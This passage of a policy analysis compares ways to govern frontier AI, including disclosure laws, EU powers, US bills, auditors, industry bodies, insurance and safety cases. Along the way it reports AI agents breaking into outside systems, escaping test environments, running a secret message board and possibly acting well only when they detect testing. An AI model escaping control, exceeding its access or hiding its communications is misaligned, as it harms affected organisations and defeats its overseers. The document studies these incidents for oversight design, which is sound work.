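| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services has enforcement powers |

New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The choice of regulator may matter more than the deadline. The act lets the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, write rules as well as enforce them, so the department might eventually say more about what a good framework contains without a new law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law with the same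 kinds of duties.

All these laws rely on a computing threshold that may already be too high. Developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could still be dangerous. SB 53 would not require a launch report for that model. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change how the law defines the models it covers.

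### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 was designed to produce evidence, but its first year has produced less than one might hope. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to compile its first anonymized summary of incidents until January 2027. The Carnegie report, which is mainly a guide to carrying out the law well, says that since the law passed, models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission, so risks that were hypothetical are now documented. It calls the law a "critical first step" and says that California still needs stronger evaluators, fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research.

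The report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at the California office that receives the incident reports. These ties are some reason to look for other evidence about how the law is working, though they don't make the report wrong.

The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face was the clearest test of California's law, and the state said that it did not meet the threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's wording makes this easy to understand. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count as critical safety incidents only if they result in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the definition of that risk starts at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category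 covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Someone could perhaps argue that the agents' secret message board qualified, but the state evidently didn't think so.

This is an awkward result for a law meant to gather evidence, because the break-in was probably the year's most informative AI incident. People learned about it anyway, from OpenAI and from METR's investigation. A defender of voluntary arrangements could fairly say they worked here when the law did not. The legislature could also lower the threshold to cover any unauthorized entry into someone else's systems. The episode therefore points to a flaw in how SB 53 was drafted more than to a flaw in disclosure in general.

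State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The law firm ZwillGen lists the provisions of SB 1047 that SB 53 left out: safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, a 72-hour reporting deadline, the ability to shut a model down fully, and larger fines based on the cost of computing. The shutdown requirement is especially relevant after OpenAI's slow response to its own monitoring alarm.

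Newsom now wants to go further. On 18 November 2026 he released recommendations that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and the state could order an emergency shutdown or cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The announcement includes no requirement that a developer wait for the state's agreement before going ahead. The state with the most experience of a disclosure law took less than a year to decide that disclosure was not enough, though defenders of SB 53 can say that a cautious first law should work this way, with the state learning something and then asking for more.

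### Lies, mistakes and outside readers

The main objection to disclosure is that it proves only that a document exists. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

The usual reply is that a company can be punished for lying in the document. SB 53 also makes it an offence for a large developer to break its own framework, so a broken promise can now lead to a fine as well as embarrassment. This improves on the Seoul pledges, but the fine is small. A company with $500 million of annual revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation, in less than 18 hours, and the leading developers are much larger. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and bad publicity would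 probably hurt a company more than the fine.

A bigger limitation is that the ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The law could hardly work without this exception, because companies would avoid saying anything definite. But if OpenAI or Anthropic had published a statement that its cybersecurity tests were sealed off, as both seem to have believed, the statement would have been false and quite possibly legal. A rating such as "low risk" is even harder to prosecute because it is a judgement. A company that finds its framework inconvenient can also weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification in time.

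A better defence of disclosure is that outsiders can find the mistakes. Goemans and colleagues published the cyberattack template, so Feakins and colleagues could show that its argument had a gap. Three officials reading it in confidence might have missed the gap. A government could get the same benefit under an approval rule by publishing the safety cases it receives, but developers would probably oppose this, and regulators in other industries often keep such documents private.

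SB 53 gives these outside readers less than they need. They get summaries of the risk assessments, possibly not until the day the model comes out, and the company may remove trade secrets and security details. The company must keep the full text for five years, but that helps investigators more than outside critics. The worst trouble of 2026 happened in internal work, yet the summaries about internal deployment go to the state in confidence and are exempt from public records requests. The state's own staff therefore have to find the errors with only a summary to work from.

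Courts can also make published promises matter. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force in the United States, because judges consider which precautions were reasonable as well as which were common. In a 1932 case, a court faulted a tugboat operator for not carrying a working radio receiver, even though most tugs lacked one, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, if one developer publishes a cheap and effective safeguard, a rival that ignores it may have trouble defending itself in court. Kierans and colleagues also think that keeping good records reduces a company's legal exposure. That gives a careful developer a selfish reason to write a safety case, though the reason is weaker for a catastrophe whose cost exceeds everything the developer owns.

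### Testing by agreement

The federal government has relied mostly on cooperation. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

Supporters of this arrangement think it produces better information than a licensing process would. A company applying for a licence has lawyers check every sentence and answers only the questions it receives, while a company working with testers as colleagues can show them unfinished work and let them talk to the engineers who know its flaws. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have exploited them to take control of that computer. OpenAI said it fixed them within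 one business day. This is a single example, reported by a company that it reflects well on, but it's hard to imagine a formal approval process producing a faster repair.

Voluntary testing may also help a government hire. A researcher who could work at a leading lab might accept a lower salary to study the newest models, but probably not to check forms. However, an agency that approves safety cases could still do its own research. Voluntary testing also has the drawback that companies decide when it happens, and in September 2026 one reportedly released a model that Britain's testers had not seen.

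The Trump administration has tried to turn cooperation into a regular system. The executive order of June 2026 invited developers to submit models for early review. By late July, officials were reportedly close to a final framework for these reviews (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). It was still unclear how a review would proceed, which models counted as frontier models, and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. The framework was still unpublished in October.

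### The June export control order

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came ten days after the administration had disclaimed any mandatory licensing. One could argue that the order still shows the informal system working, and that the government rarely has to use compulsion. Fable 5 was available again within 19 days, without a new law or a long court case, and OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 after only a request from officials.

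This reading is too generous. Export controls are compulsory, and the government imposed them after the models were on sale, so any earlier discussions had not settled the matter. To judge whether the order succeeded, an outsider would want to know what danger officials had found, whether Anthropic's changes removed it, and why officials had left GPT-5.5 alone if its capabilities were similar. Published criteria would let outsiders answer these questions. Without such criteria, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the 19 days were spent fixing a serious flaw or calming a political worry.

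The order is therefore better evidence that government control is unpredictable than that voluntary review works. It is also a bigger problem for supporters of voluntary testing than for supporters of approval. Voluntary testing depends on companies being frank with officials, and a company that has watched a competitor lose its newest products overnight has a reason to tell them less. Someone could consistently oppose both licensing and orders like this one, and ask the government to publish its criteria and limit how it uses what testers learn, but the United States doesn't currently have that system.

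### OpenAI's shared thresholds

The most ambitious voluntary proposal came from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the heads of OpenAI, on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, quotes its two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence gets, and passing each new capability threshold should "require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

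The second principle looks much like approval, because the developer can't go on until it has proved something. But the principle doesn't name anyone who has to accept the proof. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

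Constantin reports that OpenAI halted work on its strongest models in September after an agent got out of a test environment, and that OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A company that has stopped once deserves more credit than one that has only promised to stop. But OpenAI stopped after something had gone wrong, and a threshold is meant to make companies stop before that.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, testers give the model a long passage and record the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. If the probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

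perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in five, the perplexity falls to 5, and a lower score is better. The score takes little compute to calculate and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, which is attractive for an agreement among rivals. But labs would have to use the same text, split into words the same way, and the text must not have been in anyone's training data.

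The more serious problem is that perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, while the danger comes from what the model does. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. This can make it much better at hacking or running a long project without improving its perplexity. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore need very different safeguards. OpenAI calls the measure only its "closest approximation of model IQ", and it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Monitoring is a better basis for a limit, but labs would also need to agree on how to test it.

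OpenAI has been moving in this direction for some time. Its *AI progress and recommendations* argued for little extra regulation of models about as capable as those of the time, along with shared safety principles among the leading labs. In September 2026, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* asked for common measurements and incident reporting across countries, with the United States in the lead. The company seems to want light rules now and strict shared limits later, which is reasonable if someone other than the companies can tell when the strict limits are needed.

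The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the first argument against approval. If nobody knows what a sufficient safety case looks like, a developer cannot show that its safeguards are sufficient at a threshold either. Someone who rejects approval for this reason should also reject OpenAI's plan, or accept that the objection will no longer apply once the methods improve.

### Defences outside the model

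The resilience argument, which Narayanan and Kapoor made in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), doesn't depend on judging models. When a model is asked to write a persuasive email, the request usually doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or for fraud. Mail filters can check where the email came from, and browsers can check where its link leads, which gives better evidence of its purpose. If this is typical of misuse, a safety case for the model is focused on the wrong thing, and the money spent on it would do more good if it went to filters, software repairs and disease surveillance. These defences also work against models from countries where the regulator has no authority.

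Software security is the best example so far. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes a wave of disclosures that some people call "Black October", in which AI systems found critical flaws in the internet's core infrastructure so that others could fix them. Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, expects each new dangerous capability to set off a similar race to use it for defence before attackers can use it.

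The defenders need a head start to win that race. Anthropic voluntarily gave them one when it offered Mythos to selected businesses before a general release, but a less patient rival could have ended it by releasing a similar model. An approval rule could protect the head start by delaying the public launch. It could also do harm if it kept the model from defenders while officials read the safety case. The resilience argument therefore supports releasing models in stages at least as much as it counts against approval.

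Resilience also works much better for some dangers than for others. A company can send a software fix around the world in hours, although a hospital with old equipment may take years to install it. Vaccines and better ventilation take longer because they can't be delivered remotely. In the formula from the previous section, resilience reduces *H*, the harm a dangerous model would do, for every model at once, which leaves less harm for approval to prevent. But water companies and hospitals replace their systems over decades, while developers release more capable models every few months.

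## Other designs: powers to stop a release, licensed auditors and insurers

Hospitals and water companies will sometimes need more time to prepare for a new model than its developer wants to wait, so someone may have to delay its release. Under an approval system, this is the job of an official who reads every safety case before release. A government could instead step in only when something looks wrong, station inspectors inside AI companies, or make developers answer to private bodies such as licensed auditors and insurers. The main proposals differ in who pays the reviewer and what happens when the reviewer is wrong.

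| Design | Who reviews | Who pays | Who must prove what | If the reviewer misses a danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Taxpayers | The developer justifies its decision; the Commission must find a serious problem | The model stays on sale |
| Anthropic's draft US bill | Private evaluators, then officials and a judge | The developer can pay the evaluators | The government must show an imminent risk | The model stays in use |
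| Embedded examiners | Federal staff inside the company | Not settled | Examiners test whether safeguards match the hazard | The work goes ahead |
| Licensed verifiers | Private firms with a government licence | The developer | The developer must satisfy the firm | The firm may lose its licence |
| Self-regulatory body | An industry body under a public agency | Member companies | The developer must pass the body's tests | The agency can step in |
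| Compulsory insurance | Insurers | The developer, through premiums | The developer must persuade an insurer to cover it | The insurer pays, up to a limit |

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act lets officials restrict a model, but it doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing one. The Commons committee complained that Britain lacks this power to restrict models. The Act's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce serious risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

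Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that signing the EU's voluntary code of practice creates a presumption that a developer is meeting the AI Act's requirements. Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, developers send the Commission's AI Office a justification called a model report, which must also state the conditions under which the remaining risks would stop being acceptable.

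Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to act on what it reads. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, which can include taking the model off the European market. A company that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has to justify itself before the model goes on sale, but after that the Commission has to find any fault. If the Commission restricts a safe model by mistake, the developer loses sales until it can persuade the Commission or a court to lift the restriction.

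The first big test of Europe's power to stop a model may come soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins, perhaps before the end of the month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's exemption for research covers the tests in which the break-ins happened. If they are right, the power would apply only once a model is put on the market, a gap it would share with most proposals for approval.

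Martino Lena objects that developers still define most of what the Commission is enforcing. When GPT-6 Astra refused tasks in OpenAI's capability tests, OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. If a model were given 100 dangerous tasks, completed 30, failed 30 and refused 40, OpenAI's method would score it 70%, while a company that counted refusals as failures would report 30%. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, and its system card discloses it to some extent. But the card doesn't present it as a choice between risking an overestimate of the model's abilities and risking an underestimate.

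Other choices are harder to settle with better science. The same card reports that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying mainly on its good behaviour. More tests might show how much harder monitoring had become, but someone would still have to judge whether that was acceptable.

Martino Lena would have the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such choices, and require each developer to explain its choice at each one. Officials could then compare companies and question the outliers. This is probably worth doing whatever the rest of the law looks like, since a reviewer with the power to refuse approval would need the same comparison. But an official could see that a company's choice was unusual and still have no standard for deciding whether it was wrong.

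### What "imminent" means in the American bills

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had shown US lawmakers its own draft bill. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which summarizes that report, the bill would let the government seek to block a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

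Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers and their models periodically. The developer could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model's release or use.

The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder, saying that the toys he buys his children are more tightly regulated than the superintelligence he works on. He also said that without strong laws, the most advanced models are like a racing car with no brakes on the streets at night. The draft law would let officials stop a release, but only with a judge's permission.

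How judges read the word "imminent" matters a lot. Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that could help a skilled group build a biological weapon within a year. Because the attack may be a year away, a judge might well decide that it isn't imminent. But nobody can take back the weights once they are published, so an order would work only before release. A law meant to prevent harm should probably define "imminent" by how soon the chance to prevent the harm will disappear, rather than by how soon the harm will arrive.

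The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, seems to come closer to this. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the July 2026 version defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now but allows the deaths to be some way off. A court might read it less literally, and Trahan has since revised the bill.

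The two texts also differ on whether a model can stay in use during a dispute. Anthropic's draft would have the government go to court first, so the model would stay in use until a judge agreed. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. Violating an order could cost $10 million per day. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

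The government carries the burden of proof under both texts, but FRONTIER would let it act before meeting that burden. That difference could matter more than the harm levels, which are about the same in both. FRONTIER would also require every order to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. Anthropic complained in June that the Commerce Department's letter lacked specific details, and on that point FRONTIER would treat a developer better than the current system does.

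It's also unclear how much certainty a judge would require. Suppose government scientists think there is a 10% chance that a model would help someone kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, twenty times the bill's threshold. A judge who asks only whether there is a foreseeable risk could find this sufficient to stop the release, while one who asks whether the attack is more likely than not would have to allow it. In the earlier formula, the stricter reading lowers *s*, the share of dangerous models that a power to stop releases catches in time.

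The timetable in Anthropic's draft lowers *s* as well. The 72 hours start when the evaluator completes the assessment, so an evaluator who finds a danger in the first week of a month-long review could apparently wait until the end to report it. And because the reviews are periodic, a developer might release a new model between reviews. Congress could easily fix both problems by starting the 72 hours when the evaluator finds the danger and requiring a review before each major release.

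Critics can object that officials will use any of these powers too late. Defenders can reply that most models are probably safe enough and that a power to stop a release does not affect those models. A high threshold also protects companies from officials who act on a political worry. Anthropic has a clear interest in such protection after what happened in June, and its draft would prevent other federal departments from suspending models under the same framework. FRONTIER's sliding scale, which requires less proof for a short pause than for a long one, seems a better compromise than a single high threshold. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also working in September on a power to block unsafe models and a legal duty of care for AI companies.

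### Examiners inside the company

An official who waits for an evaluator's report would not have noticed Anthropic's configuration mistake. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American proposal of November 2026, would put federal examiners inside the companies that build the most advanced models. It is a policy outline with no named author or sponsor, not a bill or the administration's position.

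The proposal would first give NIST (the US standards agency), the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to publish a common scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The idea comes from the Energy Department's classification of nuclear hazards and from laboratory biosafety levels, which require much stronger containment for Ebola than for a harmless bacterium.

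The examiners would then check whether each model's safeguards match its level. They would have full access to facilities and models, and they would check each model while the company builds it, a major advantage over any review at launch. The framework limits them to national security and keeps them out of content moderation and business decisions.

It doesn't settle who would pay, though the bank and nuclear regulators it takes as models charge much of their costs to the companies they oversee. It also doesn't specify what an examiner could do about safeguards that were too weak. An examiner with no power to stop the work could see the risk of an accident and be unable to prevent it.

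The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from members of both parties, would let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a dangerous model. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal or external deployment. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the bills before Congress, but they worry about its timing because the power to order an emergency halt would start almost at once, while most of the other measures would wait 18 months. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has made a similar proposal for the EU.

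Critics of this design usually worry that examiners who spend years at one company will come to see things its way. The usual remedy is to rotate them, as nuclear regulators do with inspectors at power plants. Rotation is harder in AI because an examiner might need months to learn one company's systems and then have only a few other companies to move to. After an accident, a company could also argue that the government's examiner had seen everything and not objected.

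The hazard scale has a different weakness. The Ebola virus stays about as dangerous from one month to the next, but a model can become much more dangerous when someone gives it better tools or instructions. Its rating would have to lapse when that happens, just as a safety case does when its assumptions fail. The framework proposes testing the levels against real incidents, which should help, but a hazard level for the model wouldn't have corrected the companies' mistaken beliefs about their test environments.

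### Licensed verifiers

Governments may not be able to hire enough good examiners, so several scholars would let private firms do the work. In one version, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls "regulatory markets", the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these firms. According to the AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the reasoning is that private firms are closer to the technology than an agency is, and that competition should push them to keep improving their methods.

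Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies check that developers meet a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect developers that meet the standard from certain lawsuits when customers misuse their models. The private body would look at the whole company, because models now change so often that a certificate for one could soon be out of date. The government would authorize several such bodies and let them compete.

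Legislators have started to try this. A 2026 Connecticut law lets the state approve up to five verifiers in a pilot, and their certificates will help a company in court without fully protecting it. A California bill that offered stronger legal protection failed this session, according to AI Frontiers. The July version of FRONTIER would require verification for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

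AI Frontiers objects that in these schemes the developer typically picks and pays the verifier, so a strict verifier could lose the client to a more lenient competitor. The problem is worse than in accounting, because a large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one. Very few companies would meet FRONTIER's spending test, so a verifier that upset a single developer could lose much of its potential business.

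FRONTIER would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether the verifiers are still independent of the industry. A yearly report may reveal a loss of independence, but it wouldn't remove the incentive behind it. It would be simpler for the regulator to choose the verifier and pay it from a levy on all developers. Developers would still bear the cost, but they could no longer threaten a verifier with the loss of a contract. They would also lose the freedom to shop for the best methods, and Hadfield's competition is partly meant to reward verifiers for developing better ones.

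Competition between verifiers also has a problem when disasters are rare. Suppose again that one frontier model in a thousand would cause a catastrophe. A verifier could approve twenty models without examining them and still have a 98% chance of a clean record, so the government can't identify good verifiers by their clients' safety records. It could instead test each verifier with a model that has a deliberately hidden dangerous ability, but someone in government would have to know how to build that test. Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student, makes a similar objection in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). He argues that to check whether private auditors are producing valid results, the public body has to run its own tests, and so ends up repeating much of the auditors' work.

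FRONTIER also requires verifiers to assess whether a developer has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That judgment is partly technical, but it also depends on how much danger the public should accept in exchange for those benefits, and the developer would be paying the firm that makes it. A government could use private firms for testing and still set the acceptable level of risk itself.

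### How much an audit can establish

The reliability of a verifier's certificate depends on how much access the verifier had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to show this. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine more of the company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. At the top level, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

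The paper describes the first level as the best of current practice. It recommends that frontier AI start there and that the leading developers reach the second level soon. It finds that the two highest levels are not yet possible, technically or organizationally. This means no auditor can currently promise to catch a developer that lies skilfully. A government reviewer would face the same limit without new methods or much deeper access.

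Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when their assumptions stop being true. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties and make people wait before moving between auditors and the AI industry. They would also create an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modeled on the body that has overseen American accounting firms since the corporate scandals of the early 2000s. Some of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate or insure AI systems and might gain business from its proposals, though they are also among the people who know best what an audit can do.

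The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a federal plan with compulsory audits would depend on methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet and would take years to develop. The levels partly address this, since a law could require the first level now and raise the requirement as auditors improve. But the public would have to understand that the first certificates meant fairly little, and companies would have a strong incentive to exaggerate their significance in advertising.

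The White House accord is about to provide an early trial. Stan reports that the six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, which fall after the deadline for hiring the auditors. The auditors may start work before anyone has settled the standards they are to check.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), together with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups, argued that audits must be mandatory and independent, and that the government must set the safety standards. Independent audits need such standards because an auditor who checks a company against its own rules can find that it followed them all and still learn little about whether the model is safe.

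### An industry body with legal force

Thomas would have AI companies write the rules together, under government supervision. His model is FINRA, the body that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms must belong to it to trade securities, and their fees provide its $1.3 billion budget. FINRA writes and enforces the rules, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can approve, change or reject them. Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Bigger ones need advance approval, which often takes a few months.

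For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every large developer to join an industry body. The Frontier Model Forum, which most leading labs have already joined, could become that body. The labs would fund it, so it could pay market salaries. It could also borrow their safety staff to write audit rules, somewhat as aviation regulators let a manufacturer's employees carry out part of a review. Because its rivals would face the same rules, a lab wouldn't fall behind by spending more time on safety.

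In Thomas's example, a lab builds a model that scores above a set threshold on a test for biological risks. The lab must then submit the results of further tests before deployment, and if they are poor, it must add safeguards or not release the model. If the lab goes ahead anyway, the body can suspend the model and fine the lab. This is close to approval, because the lab has to satisfy the body before it can release a dangerous model, but the body's board includes the lab and its competitors.

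*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned on 30 November that big tech should not be trusted to regulate itself. Finance offers some evidence for this concern. A pricing scandal on one of the American stock exchanges in 1994 led the SEC to demand more outsiders on governing boards, and Bernie Madoff ran his fraud under the industry's supervision. An AI industry body would also have perhaps a dozen members, compared with more than 3,000 at FINRA, so a few powerful companies could dominate it.

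Thomas replies that a dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000, and that each lab's representative would sit beside independent directors approved by the agency. He adds that the SEC has repeatedly compared the model with the alternatives and kept it. These are fair points. Incumbents would also gain little by using costly rules to keep out small rivals, since a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing.

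The agency's job is harder when every lab would like the same rule to be weaker. No member would complain, so the agency would have to notice by itself that a testing threshold was too lenient. It would need people who understand frontier models about as well as the labs do. The design reduces how many such people the government must hire, but the government still needs some.

### Making insurers carry the risk

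AI Frontiers proposes a law requiring developers to carry liability insurance, because an insurer, unlike a hired auditor, risks its own money when it passes a dangerous model. The insurer should therefore want to inspect the developer carefully and charge more for poor safeguards. A developer that no insurer would cover could not legally go ahead, so in practice insurers would give or refuse permission.

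The insurance scheme works only if victims can sue. Ball's plan would protect developers from some lawsuits in exchange for certification, and an insurer has little reason to investigate a harm its client can't be held liable for. To combine the two schemes, a legislature would have to decide carefully which claims the protection covers.

The bigger problem is the size of the worst losses. Thomas points out that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers in the United States offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single airliner, and the government provides another layer above that. An AI insurer with the same limit would ignore most of the danger. In the earlier illustration, with odds of one in a thousand, society's expected loss was $1 billion per model. The insurer can lose at most $500 million, so its expected loss is $500,000. It would have no commercial reason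 to spend more than that on checking the model for this danger, even if a $5 million inspection would almost certainly find it.

Insurers would also have trouble setting a price, because they usually work from records of past losses and none exist for an AI catastrophe. Cyber insurance, the closest comparison, took decades to make customers noticeably safer. According to Thomas, the recent gains came mostly from requiring familiar precautions such as prompt software updates and two-step login. He concludes that insurance can get rid of the worst practices but is less suited to finding the best ones.

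Insurance may be more useful than that suggests, because several of the failures of 2026 were fairly ordinary bad practices, such as test machines with an open internet connection and an alarm that didn't shut anything down. An insurer could refuse cover until the developer fixed these, without estimating the odds of a catastrophe. It could price cover for break-ins and outages using claims as they came in, and the precautions it required would probably also make some of the larger disasters less likely.

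The government could sell developers a second layer of cover for losses above the limit of private insurance, as it does for nuclear power. If the fee were the same for everyone, a careless developer would pay no more than a careful one. To charge according to risk, officials would have to judge how dangerous each developer's models were, and for that they would need much the same evidence as a regulator reading safety cases.

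## Whether a sound safety case can be written for a frontier model

Officials, auditors and insurers would all need the developer to show that its model is safe. A developer can argue that the model cannot do serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model would not try. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues set out these categories in *Safety Cases* (2024), and much of the later work builds on them.

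| Argument | Claim | Main evidence | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not do the harm, even with every safeguard off | Tests of dangerous abilities | A better model, or better tools for the same one |
| Safeguards | The model could do the harm, but something would stop it | Attempts by skilled people to get past the safeguards | A new way past them |
| Trustworthiness | The model could do the harm but would not try | Behaviour in tests, records of training, study of the model's internals | Signs that the model behaves well only when it recognises a test |

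### Why the easiest argument runs out

An inability argument weakens as models improve, even before it becomes false. In the invented hacking example from the first section, non-experts using the model solved 15% of the tasks, and the limit was the 40% that apprentices solved. The true figure for non-experts could have been twice as high and the claim would still have held. If non-experts solve 35% with the next model, a slightly better prompt could push them past the limit, so the developer needs a much more accurate test to support the same claim. Once the true figure is over the limit, the argument fails however accurate the test is. Developers can't easily keep a model below the limit, because customers want it to find flaws in their own software, and a model that can do that can also find them in other people's.

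Google DeepMind's published case shows how quickly such an argument can become outdated. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues gave models five tests of whether they could get around oversight and eleven of how well they understood their own situation. They argued that a model that failed these tests was almost certainly unable to do severe harm by secretly working against its users, and they found nothing worrying in the models of the time. A year later, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment. The incident doesn't refute the 2025 case, because it involved another company's models, but nobody should assume that the same argument would work for the models of late 2026.

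In a safeguards argument, the developer concedes that the model is dangerous. To prevent misuse, it trains the model to refuse, filters requests and bans accounts, then hires skilled people to try to get past these safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) converts the effort this takes into an estimate of risk. Suppose that 1,000 people a year would like the model's help with an attack, that getting past the safeguards takes a week of work, and that only 2% of them would persist that long. If 5% of those 20 people then succeeded, the developer should expect one attack a year. But if somebody posts a working bypass online, all 1,000 can use it within minutes, and the same success rate gives 50 attacks. The case therefore depends heavily on how quickly the developer notices and closes a bypass. Developers also use safeguards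 against the model itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a typical combination of sealed test environments, monitoring and blocking.

To argue that a model would not try to do harm, a developer needs evidence about situations that nobody has tested. Good behaviour in tests is some evidence, but Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a model might change its behaviour to pass. They expected that developers would increasingly need to understand how a model works inside, and noted that even the developers did not have this understanding.

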